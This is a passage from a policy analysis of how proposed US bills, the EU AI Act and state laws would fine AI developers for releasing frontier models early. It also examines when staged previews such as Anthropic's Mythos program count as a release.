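At the American daily maximum, the developer that launched ten days early would owe $530,880, whatever its sales. Under a 10% cap, it could owe up to $2 billion if its annual sales were $20 billion. But the cap is zero for a company with no sales, such as Grail when Illumina agreed to buy it. An AI company can raise billions from investors before it sells anything, so a law that bases the cap on turnover should set a fixed sum as an alternative maximum. It should also state which year's turnover counts, since a young company's sales can multiply between the launch and the fine.

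Daily fines are better at making a violator stop, because each further day increases the total. The Commission has to consider duration when it sets a turnover fine, but the cap is the same for one day as for three years. A daily fine set as a percentage of turnover, like the one in Article 15, increases with both the size of the company and the length of the violation. If it applied from the day of the premature release, and not only after an order, it would avoid the main weakness of each system.

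A company can calculate its maximum daily fine on the day it breaks the rule if it knows how many violations a court would count. Turnover fines are harder to predict below the cap, and the Commission has no published method for calculating them in gun-jumping cases. Canon was fined about 0.1% of its turnover, Altice about 1% (according to Wolters Kluwer's *EC Imposes Unprecedented Fines on Illumina and Grail for Gun Jumping*), and Illumina 10%. For the developer with $20 billion in sales, those percentages would mean fines of $20 million, $200 million or $2 billion. This uncertainty may deter a cautious company, but it also gives a fined company more to argue about in court.

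Daily fines and turnover fines both work best when the authority can undo the breach. Illumina could spin off Grail almost three years after buying it because the two had stayed separate, so the fine had to outweigh only what Illumina might gain from owning Grail in the meantime. Similarly, a fine for releasing a hosted model would have to outweigh only what the developer might gain before switching it off, although interim measures that took ten weeks would come too late for a 30-day hold. If the developer has published the weights, no order could take the model back, so a daily fine would have no natural end date. A turnover fine doesn't need an end date, but it would have to outweigh everything the developer gained from the release.

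## Penalty clauses in proposed and existing AI laws

The European Union, California and New York have written fines for AI developers into law, but none of these laws makes a developer wait before releasing a model. Only bills in Congress would do that. The fines in those bills range from $10,000 to $10 million a day, while the maximum under American merger law is $53,088 a day. The bill closest to a hold is worded so that a developer could launch ten days early without owing a fine.

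### Which texts require a wait

In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. It would require a developer to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it. The NSA would then send security guidance, which the developer could ignore. The NSA could neither extend the 21 days nor forbid the release, so this is a weak hold. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* lists the bill as referred to the Senate Commerce Committee.

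Warner tried again on September 24 with Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that their Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The bill's 45-day access period is more than twice as long as the one in S. 5061. Grube (2026) reported in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* that the two senators and Andy Kim of New Jersey tried to force a vote on the bill, which would require developers to share any new model with the government before releasing it to the public. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection blocked them.

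An older bill sets a condition for release but no waiting period. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote a year later. The bill would create a testing programme in the US Department of Energy and forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without taking part. Participants would have to hand over code, training data or weights when the department asked for them. The bill does not say that testing must finish before launch, so a developer that had joined and met every request could arguably release its model the next day.

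Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a longer and more detailed bill in the House in July 2026, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would make developers publish a report on each new frontier model "before, or concurrently with" its deployment, so they could release the report and the model at the same time. The largest developers would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. Neither requirement is a pre-release hold, and a commentary titled *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* called the bill "a visibility bill at heart". But the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model by emergency order, and violating that order would carry the heaviest penalties in any of these texts.

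The European and state laws mainly require documents and reports. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission have a model restricted or withdrawn, but a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Amount | Accrual | Cure period | Enforcer | Criminal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5061 (bill) | Release without giving the NSA 21 days' access | At least $100,000 a day, no cap | Each day a model "controlled by that person" is available without NSA guidance | 7 days, and the developer must withdraw the model | US attorney general | Unclear |
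| S. 2938 (bill) | Refusing to take part in testing, or deploying without taking part | At least $1 million a day, no cap | Each day of the violation | None | Not named | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), ordinary duties | Missing or false reports, missing audits and similar failures | Up to $1 million per violation | Each day is a separate violation | None | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | None |
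| FRONTIER Act (bill), registration | Developing, deploying or operating a model without a current disclosure statement | $10,000 a day, fixed | Each day of noncompliance | None | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), emergency orders | Violating an order | Up to $10 million per violation | Each day is a separate violation | Usually before the order, none after a breach | US attorney general | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison if wilful |
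| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breaching duties on general-purpose models, or ignoring a Commission measure | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No daily count, but duration affects the amount | None | European Commission | None |
| California SB 53 | Breaching publication, reporting or framework duties | Up to $1 million per violation | Per violation | None | State attorney general | None |
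| New York RAISE Act | Breaching publication, reporting or framework duties | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Per violation | None | State attorney general | None |

### A fine that counts the wrong days

S. 5061 requires that the NSA get access to a model 21 days before release. Anyone who breaks that duty faces a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance", so the total depends on how long the model is available without the guidance rather than on how late the NSA gets access. The law firm King & Spalding reads the clause the same way in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*.

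Suppose a developer gives the NSA access on March 1 and is allowed to launch on March 22, but launches ten days early, on March 12. If the NSA sent its guidance on March 10, the developer has broken the law, but there are no days to fine it for because the model was never available without the guidance. If the guidance arrives on March 15, the model was available without it for three days and the minimum fine is $300,000. If the guidance never arrives, the fine keeps growing after March 22, even though the developer could lawfully have launched on that date if it had waited.

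The bill sets no deadline for the guidance, so the size of the fine depends largely on how fast the NSA works. A delay by the agency could cost a developer tens of millions of dollars, while quick guidance would eliminate the penalty for launching early. A developer that waits the full 21 days owes no fine in either case, because the fine applies only to those who broke the access rule.

The drafters may have wanted developers to have the guidance before launch, which is a sensible aim, but if so, the duty should explicitly require this. If the aim is a 21-day wait, the fine should accrue for each day the model is available before the NSA has had 21 days of access. For a developer that never contacted the NSA, the fine would then accrue until the agency had had the model for 21 days. Merger law works much like this when a company fails to file.

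S. 5061 also requires developers to register a frontier model before release with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Its penalty clause covers only the NSA access rule, so failing to register would carry no fine of its own.

### Models "controlled by that person"

The same clause counts only days on which a model "controlled by that person" is available. This causes little trouble for a hosted release, because the developer controls the model and can end the count by switching it off. That is true even when a cloud partner runs the computers, as long as the contract lets the developer cut off access.

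Once a developer has published a model's weights, it does not control the copies that other people have downloaded. A court could read "model" as the particular copy. The fine would then stop when the developer took down the download page, perhaps a day after publication, even though the model was still circulating. Or the court could read "model" as the product as a whole and find that the developer still controls it, for example through its licence terms. The fine would then continue until the NSA sent guidance. The developer could get the guidance sooner by belatedly giving the agency access, but it could not end the fine by withdrawing the model.

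The narrower reading seems more natural, since a person doesn't ordinarily control a file on a stranger's computer. But it also leads to a smaller penalty for the release that is harder to undo. A developer that kept selling hosted access for a month could owe at least $3 million, while one that published its weights and removed the page the next day might owe $100,000 or $200,000. Congress could avoid this by counting days from publication until the NSA finishes its review, regardless of who holds the copies.

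### Seven days to withdraw

Before suing under S. 5061, the attorney general would have to notify the developer and give it seven days to comply. To comply, the developer would have to show that it has withdrawn the model from commerce and given the NSA access. The obvious reading is that a cure cancels the fine, since the bill calls the provision a "right to cure", but the bill does not state this outright.

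A cure period makes some sense here because a developer could conclude in good faith that its model fell outside the bill's definition of a frontier model, and learn only from the notice that the government disagreed. The definition covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health, and a new board at NIST would work out which capabilities qualify. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act leave less room for mistakes about coverage, because both cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and developers can work out that figure themselves.

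But the bill doesn't limit the cure to honest mistakes. A developer could launch a model early on purpose, wait for the notice, withdraw the model on the seventh day and pay nothing. The head start would last longer than a week, because the director of NIST must first determine that there was a violation and tell the attorney general, who then sends the notice. If that took ten days, the developer would have 17 days of sales and publicity. It could do the same with its next model, since the bill doesn't restrict the cure to a first violation.

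A publisher of weights can give the NSA access within the seven days, but it can't show that it has withdrawn a model that anyone can still download and share. A lenient attorney general might accept the removal of the download page. Read literally, though, the clause would deny the cure to an honest publisher that misjudged its model but allow it to a hosted developer that broke the rule deliberately. The clause is harsh on the publisher here, but it may be very lenient elsewhere if "controlled" is read narrowly.

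The simplest fix would be for curing a violation to stop further daily fines without erasing those already accrued. Congress could also reserve full forgiveness for a first violation by a developer with a reasonable argument that its model was not covered. American merger officials already show similar leniency towards a first, accidental failure to file.

### Minimum fines and maximum fines

American merger law, the FRONTIER Act and Warner's September bill all cap the daily fine. S. 5061 and S. 2938 instead set a minimum with no upper limit. A ten-day violation would cost at least $1 million under S. 5061 if no guidance arrived in that time, and at least $10 million under S. 2938. A single ten-day violation would cost at most $2.5 million under the September bill.

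A minimum limits how far a judge can cut the fine. Most gun-jumping cases ended in settlements below the legal maximum, and a company planning a violation could reasonably expect the same. With a minimum, it could not count on a lenient court, although the government might still settle by agreeing that the violation lasted fewer days. But a minimum also applies to small failures. Under S. 2938, a developer that was a day late handing over one set of training data would owe $1 million, the same as for a day of openly defying the programme. Officials might be reluctant to bring such a case, and the developer could argue that the fine violates the constitutional ban on excessive fines. None of the American fines depends on the size of the company, which affects whether they would deter a large one.

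S. 2938 has an advantage over the other bills because its fine can start before there is a model to release. The fine applies to anyone who refuses to take part in the testing programme, including a developer that has only begun to train an advanced system, and the government could seek $1 million a day. The fine also has a clear end point, even after weights are published, because the developer can end the violation by joining the programme and supplying what the department asks for, though this would not recover the weights.

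Under S. 5061, the attorney general would bring the case, but S. 2938 does not specify who would. Both bills say that a violator "shall be fined", without stating whether the fine is civil or criminal. The FRONTIER Act calls its daily money penalties "civil" and uses "shall be fined" only in its criminal clause. Whether a fine is civil or criminal matters because prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while the government can win a civil penalty on a lower standard of proof. Adding the word "civil" to the two Senate bills would make clear which standard applies.

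The FRONTIER Act is also unclear about the penalty for failing to register. It sets a fixed penalty of $10,000 a day for developing, deploying or operating a model without a current disclosure statement, which names the company's owners and contacts. But the registration rule is in section 4, and the bill also allows a penalty of up to $1 million a day for violating anything in that section. A court would probably apply the specific penalty over the general one. If so, a developer with more than $1 billion in recent AI spending, the threshold for compulsory registration, could stay unregistered for a year for $3.65 million.

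### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve specific behaviour, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending". Because this describes the risk rather than the disaster, the power may extend to models that present a current risk of a disaster that is still far off.

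An order has two stages, starting with a provisional order that requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to respond and to cure the problem. The secretary can skip this step if the danger is too pressing, but must explain why in writing and offer the chance to cure promptly afterwards. A chance to cure makes more sense here than in S. 5061, because the developer has not yet violated anything and may be able to remove the danger without withdrawing the model, for instance by adding safeguards.

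Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. The developer has until March 11 to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request, by April 10 at the latest. The secretary bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order, but may choose the hearing officer. The provisional order lapses on April 15, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is earlier. To keep the model off the market, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings before the provisional order lapses. A final order issued on April 14 would last 90 days, until July 13. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts.

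These deadlines bind the secretary too. If the developer asks for a hearing and the secretary fails to decide in time, the provisional order lapses and no final order can follow it. The secretary cannot then issue another provisional order on the same facts. A developer can also apply at any time to have an order lifted, and must get an answer within 14 days.

Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. A provisional order could therefore last the maximum 45 days without a judge examining the evidence. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days and could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the suit unless the court suspended it.

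The FRONTIER Act bars a court from re-examining a final order's validity when the government sues to enforce it, so the developer has to obey the order first and bring its own challenge. Illumina did not obey first in Europe and escaped its fine. The Act makes that approach riskier but doesn't fully rule it out, because it does not say what happens to penalties already owed if the developer later wins its own case.

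The bill also avoids the gap in American merger law, where the power to order compliance depends on a company's failure to file or to answer. If the attorney general shows that someone has violated an emergency order, or is about to, the court "shall issue" an injunction or similar order, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. For a hosted model, this power is probably more useful than the penalty of $10 million a day, since it could stop a launch before it happened. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years, so the clause covers an executive who gives the instruction to launch.

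An order covers modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned ones, and later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs, as in distillation. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who downloaded the weights before the order and has no connection with the developer could keep using them.

The bill gives the secretary no dependable way to learn about a dangerous model before its launch. A developer can publish its public report as late as launch day. Outside assessors help, because they can see a developer's internal records, must reassess it at least every six months and have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. But only a "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, has to hire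 one. A smaller developer could train a comparable model and publish the weights with its report, and the secretary could then suspend only the developer's own use of the model. A short hold before release would give the secretary the time to act that the bill assumes.

If the bill passed, any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask a court to declare it so. The administration relied on OpenAI's consent when it asked the company to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6. Under the bill, a developer facing a similar request would be in a stronger position to refuse.

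### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, took effect on August 2, 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when the rules took effect, companies have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Mills reported that the Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 AI companies on September 1, 2026.

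Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article uses the word "request", but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The Commission can impose the same fine for giving misleading answers or refusing it access to a model for evaluation. It can therefore punish a company for hiding information about a model without proving that the model is dangerous, just as the British authority could fine Facebook for withholding information about Giphy.

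The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in sales could be fined up to $600 million, less than a third of the maximum for gun-jumping under EU merger law. For companies with sales below €500 million, including those with no sales, the maximum is €15 million.

The AI Act has no standstill obligation. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the training compute threshold at which the law presumes systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Commission may hear of a model before its release, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing it. After release, the Commission can have the model restricted or withdrawn. That could work well for a hosted model if officials acted quickly, but not for published weights. Article 101 sets no daily fine,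 so a developer that defied a withdrawal request would face a larger fine for a longer delay only if the Commission took the duration into account and the total was still below the cap.

### State fines and federal pre-emption

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows the state attorney general to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The RAISE Act covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must register by January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027.

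*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers have to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, publish information about new models and report serious incidents, which New York requires within 72 hours. Releasing a model without the required documents can breach these laws, but they don't require a waiting period between finishing the documents and releasing the model.

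The California and New York fines are also per violation, and neither law has a clause that makes each day a new violation. A developer that launched without its report and published it ten days later would probably owe at most $1 million in California. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could owe up to $10 million. An earlier House discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also had penalties of up to $1 million a day, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

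Both House texts would override some state laws. The discussion draft would displace state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act would displace only state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting by developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, who supports the act, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. In exchange, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for the federal penalties.

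The override would also apply to future state laws. It covers any requirement that a developer obtain outside approval as a condition of releasing a model, or hand over weights for an outside evaluation of catastrophic risk. A state probably could not impose its own hold, even though the FRONTIER Act creates no federal one.

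## When a staged preview counts as a release

A daily fine for premature release starts on the day of the release, so the rules for a hold have to define what counts as one. The definition matters most for staged previews, in which a developer gives a limited group access to a model before everyone else. If a preview counts as a release, those users must wait until the hold ends. Otherwise, the developer can sell access while officials are still testing the model.

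Suppose a hold runs from March 1 through March 30, and releasing the model early carries a fine of $1 million a day until the hold expires. On March 8 the developer sells access to 50 companies it has vetted. On March 15 it puts the model on a public comparison website under a false name, and on March 21 it launches the model for everyone. If any outside access counts as a release, the violation lasts 23 days and costs the developer $23 million. If only public access counts, the violation lasts 16 days, and if only the official launch counts, it lasts 10 days.

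### Four ways to word the trigger

S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the US Senate, has the broadest wording. It defines "deploy" to mean "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" an advanced system "outside the custody of the developer", and it expressly includes open-source releases. Giving even one outside user access counts as deployment, whether or not that user pays. A hold with this definition would stop a developer from giving independent safety testers access to the model, since they also work outside the developer's custody.

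The definition is also ambiguous, because "outside the custody" could describe either the people who get access or the system itself. A hosted model never leaves its developer's custody, so on the second reading even a worldwide launch would not be a deployment. A court would probably reject that reading because it would exempt most commercial models. Congress could remove the doubt by writing "to any person outside the developer".

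Under S. 5061, Warner's July bill, the NSA must have access 21 days before a provider "introduces into interstate or foreign commerce" a frontier model. Neither the bill's general definitions nor those for its testing section explain the phrase. The section's heading refers to testing "prior to public release", and the bill's registry is for models "available to the public", so the drafters may have had a general launch in mind. But the duty itself is worded more broadly, and American courts do not let a heading override clear text.

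Federal drug law uses nearly the same phrase to cover a single shipment across a state line, even one for a clinical trial. Congress therefore wrote an exemption for experimental drugs. To use it, a company submits its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and normally waits 30 days before starting a trial. S. 5061 has no such exemption. If a court followed the drug cases, the preview on March 8 would be a release.

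The EU AI Act uses the term "placing on the market", which it defines as first making a model available on the EU market. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". A developer therefore can't avoid the definition by waiving the fee, though a purely scientific trial could fall outside it. The act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The act has no pre-release hold, so the definition currently determines only when other duties apply.

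Executive Order 14409 puts the preview after the government's review. In the Federal Register text, the review period of up to 30 days comes before the date when developers plan to "release such models to other trusted partners". So the order uses the word "release" even for access by a few partners, and "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner. If Congress made this clause mandatory, the preview on March 8 would be premature, because the government would have had the model to itself for only seven days.

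The order lets developers and officials choose the partners together but sets no criteria for them. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that the order does not define the term. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. A developer facing a fine would need to know which partners it could admit and when.

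### Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The launch partners used the model to look for flaws they could fix before attackers found them.

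Anthropic called this a "gated research preview" but charged commercial prices of $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Participants reached the model through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, so this was a hosted release.

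In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access once they met its security requirements. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the expansion included Samsung and NATO.

Whether Anthropic had released the model depends on the definition of release. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) says the company "opted not to release" it and instead gave it to a select group, which is a natural description of a model the public cannot use. Under S. 2938, however, Anthropic would have deployed it on the first day of the preview. S. 5061 would probably cover the preview too, and so would the AI Act once a customer in the EU had access.

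A hold that applied only before a general launch would never have applied to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic replaced it with Mythos 5 in June and again limited access to selected partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer version, which the company sells only to vetted organisations. A developer could operate this way for years without a general launch, so a hold has to cover previews in some way.

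Staged releases are older than commercial chatbots. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but published the weights of only the smallest of its four versions, citing the risk of misuse. It published the two middle versions in May and August and the largest in November. Some university researchers got early access to larger versions under legal agreements. Two graduate students published a replica of the largest version in August, three months before OpenAI released the original.

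Each stage of GPT-2's release made a different model permanently available, whereas Anthropic widened access to one model that it could still switch off. Under any of these definitions, GPT-2 would count as four releases, and a hold would have had to apply to each version separately.

### The Ernst & Young test

European courts have had to decide which steps towards a merger breach the standstill obligation. The leading case concerns KPMG Denmark, an accounting firm that agreed in November 2013 to merge with Ernst & Young's Danish business. KPMG Denmark belonged to the international KPMG network under a cooperation agreement, and on the day it signed the merger agreement, it gave notice that it would leave the network.

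The Danish competition authority approved the merger six months later but then decided that giving notice had been gun-jumping. It argued that the notice was specific to the merger, was irreversible and could affect the market before approval. It also referred the case to a state prosecutor to consider criminal penalties, according to Clifford Chance's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the EU Merger Regulation prohibition* (2018).

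Ernst & Young challenged the decision, and a Danish court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the standstill rule. In its 2018 judgment, Case C-633/16, the Court held that the rule covers only steps that contribute "in whole or in part, in fact or in law" to a change in control of the target. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb traces this limit to the EU's definition of a merger as a lasting change of control, where control means the possibility of decisive influence over a company. KPMG Denmark's notice ended its ties with its old network but gave Ernst & Young no influence over KPMG Denmark. The Court held that this settled the question, "irrespective of whether that termination has produced market effects" (paragraph 62, quoted in Lexgo's *No gun jumping in EY case says ECJ*).

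The test still covers some partial steps. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* explains that if a merger has several linked steps, the companies need clearance before the first, which is why Canon's use of an interim buyer was a breach. Bird & Bird's *European Court of Justice clarifies that gun-jumping requires change of control* warns that even a promise to end existing business relationships could be gun-jumping if it lets the buyer dictate how the target changes its business, much as XCL's contract did in the American oil case.

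For an AI hold, the equivalent test would be whether a step contributes to a lasting loss of the developer's control over the model. Giving a partner the weights would breach the hold at once. Preparing advertisements or signing up customers for launch day would be lawful. Hosted access would also be lawful, because the developer can end it.

The analogy fails for this last result. Merger control exists to prevent harm that arises when one company controls another, so a test based on control suits it. But people can do harm with an AI model without controlling it, just by sending it requests.

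In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, as a hosted model. Three days later, the government issued an export control directive against both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a "commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and says the company was removing access for all of them. Because Anthropic had kept control of the model throughout, even this launch would not have been a release under a test based only on control.

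### Professional investors and the general public

In American securities law, gun-jumping also means offering a company's shares to the public too early. The Securities Act of 1933 generally forbids a company to offer shares before it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or to sell them before that statement takes effect. An offer can include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares. In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company first sold shares to the public. Google reprinted the interview in its prospectus and warned that it might have to buy shares back if a court found a violation.

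The rules are looser for professional investors. In 2012 Congress added section 5(d), which lets companies below a revenue limit discuss a planned offering with large institutions before filing, to gauge their interest. The SEC's Rule 163B extended this to all companies in 2019. Many of the eligible institutions have at least $100 million invested in securities. A company can talk to as many of them as it likes, but it cannot sell them shares in the offering until the registration takes effect.

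A separate exemption lets companies sell shares privately without registering them. In SEC v. Ralston Purina (1953), an animal feed company had offered shares to hundreds of employees it described as key, including a stenographer and a bakeshop foreman. The Supreme Court ruled that the exemption depended on whether the people offered shares could "fend for themselves", and that there was no fixed limit on their number. Ralston Purina lost because the employees had no access to the kind of information registration would have given them.

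An AI law could adopt the Court's approach of considering who the users are before how many there are, but it would need different criteria for vetting them. Securities law protects the people who receive the offer, so their wealth and experience are good reasons to relax the rules. Because a hold is meant to protect everyone else from the people who receive the model, it especially should not exempt a skilled hacker with a large budget. Vetting would have to cover what an organisation wants the model for and how well it guards its accounts.

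The analogy also fails because an investor in those early talks gets only information, while a preview user gets a working product. A private share sale is closer, since the buyers receive shares but usually have to wait at least six months before reselling them to the public. A contract can similarly forbid a partner to pass on a model's weights. But if the partner does so anyway, a court cannot recover every copy, whereas it could cancel a share sale and order a refund.

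### Hard cases

The table shows how three of the definitions would probably apply if each were the trigger for a hold.

| Case | S. 2938: "deploy" | S. 5061: "introduces into" commerce | EU AI Act: "placing on the market" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, hosted trial for safety testers | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| Paid preview for vetted companies | Yes | Probably | Yes, if offered in the EU |
| Unnamed model on a public comparison site | Yes | Probably | Probably, if open to EU users |
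| Use by the developer's own staff | No | Probably not | No, with exceptions |
| Launch abroad only | Yes | Yes, but perhaps without a fine | Only if the EU is included |
| Update of a cleared model | Yes, if it counts as a separate model | Unclear | Not if it counts as the same model |
| Weights given to one partner | Yes | Probably | Yes, if supplied commercially in the EU |

Public comparison sites let developers easily put an unreleased model in front of strangers. On LMArena, the best known, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. OpenAI tested GPT-4o there under a code name shortly before launching it in May 2024. A hold should treat this kind of test as a public release, because nobody vets the visitors. They cannot choose which model answers, which makes the site poorly suited to a long hacking campaign, but a patient visitor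 can repeat a question until the right model appears. Developers should also have to tell the authority their models' code names, because an official browsing the site could not otherwise tell whose model was answering.

Use by the developer's own staff is harder to classify. S. 2938 leaves it out, and the AI Act's explanatory notes exempt purely internal uses that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. The framework under the executive order may be stricter. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review and that detailed logs would be kept of who used them. Axios did not say whether it meant the developer's employees or the government's.

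Export law can apply even within a company, because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export". The June directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A complete ban on staff use would defeat the purpose of a hold, since employees need to use the model to build and test its safeguards. A better rule would let them use it for that work, with their use logged, but not for the company's ordinary business.

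A developer might also launch abroad first. Both Senate bills cover "interstate or foreign commerce", so an American company could not avoid them by starting in Canada. But S. 5061's penalty clause counts days on which a model is available through "interstate and foreign commerce". Read literally, the clause would impose no fine for a model available only abroad. This looks like a drafting mistake, and changing "and" to "or" would fix it.

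The June directive barred only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Export controls can evidently stop a hosted release quickly, but officials used them only after launch, and they are a clumsy substitute for a rule about when a release may begin.

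Updates raise the question of how much a model can change before it needs a new hold. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, one of the cybersecurity tests Anthropic uses, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. A small change in version number can therefore come with a large gain in the ability that most worries reviewers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards, so permission to launch Fable should not have covered a public launch of Mythos.

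But requiring a new hold for every change would delay repairs. After the directive, Anthropic trained a better classifier (a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests), which stopped the reported method of bypassing Fable's safeguards in over 99% of cases. The law could require a new hold if an update raises test scores by a set margin or loosens safeguards, but not if it only tightens them.

Giving the weights to a single partner involves the fewest recipients but is the hardest step to reverse, especially if the partner leaks them. If a cloud company only runs the model for the developer's approved customers, the release is still a hosted one. But a partner that can study, alter or use the weights for its own purposes has received the model, and this should count as a release under the hold.

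### Should previews be allowed during a hold?

Previews give defenders time. By the time Anthropic expanded the programme, its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. A 30-day hold that barred previews would have delayed that work by up to a month. Ball and Frazier argue that developers learn what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse. OpenAI built a model with similar hacking abilities soon after Mythos Preview, so defenders could not count on years to prepare.

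We cannot infer how many flaws were repaired from how many were found. The benefits of a preview may also be uneven. Ball and Frazier worry most about small businesses, nonprofits and local governments, which often lack the staff to respond. The named launch partners were mostly large technology companies. Their early access helps a small business only if the partners fix software the business uses and the business installs the update.

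Outside users can also find faults that the developer's testers missed. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic, the American and British governments and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Within three days of the launch, the government had learned of a bypass that researchers at Amazon had found. Anthropic considered it minor, since weaker models could find the same software flaws without a bypass. Still, a preview of the public version with its safeguards in place might have revealed the problem before hundreds of millions of people had access.

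The main argument against previews is that a large one is effectively a release. Anthropic's programme grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, and some of them have tens of thousands of employees. The more organisations rely on a model, the harder it is for officials to block its launch, even if it does badly in their tests.

Previews can also distort competition. Fenwick warns that early access could give the companies that get it a real commercial advantage. It also reports that policy analysts worry the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies that fall out of favour. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that risk, although an appeal would have to be very fast to help during a 30-day hold.

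On balance, the evidence favours allowing small previews for defence and testing. Finding flaws with Mythos Preview has been a substantial benefit, and a total ban would also keep out the independent testers who make a hold worthwhile. If the law makes an exception for these previews, it also has to stop developers from using it to launch early.

### Where to draw the line

The power to cut off access is a sensible minimum condition for a preview, since without it the authority could not stop a preview that went wrong. But it does not distinguish a preview from a launch, because Anthropic switched off both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the same day.

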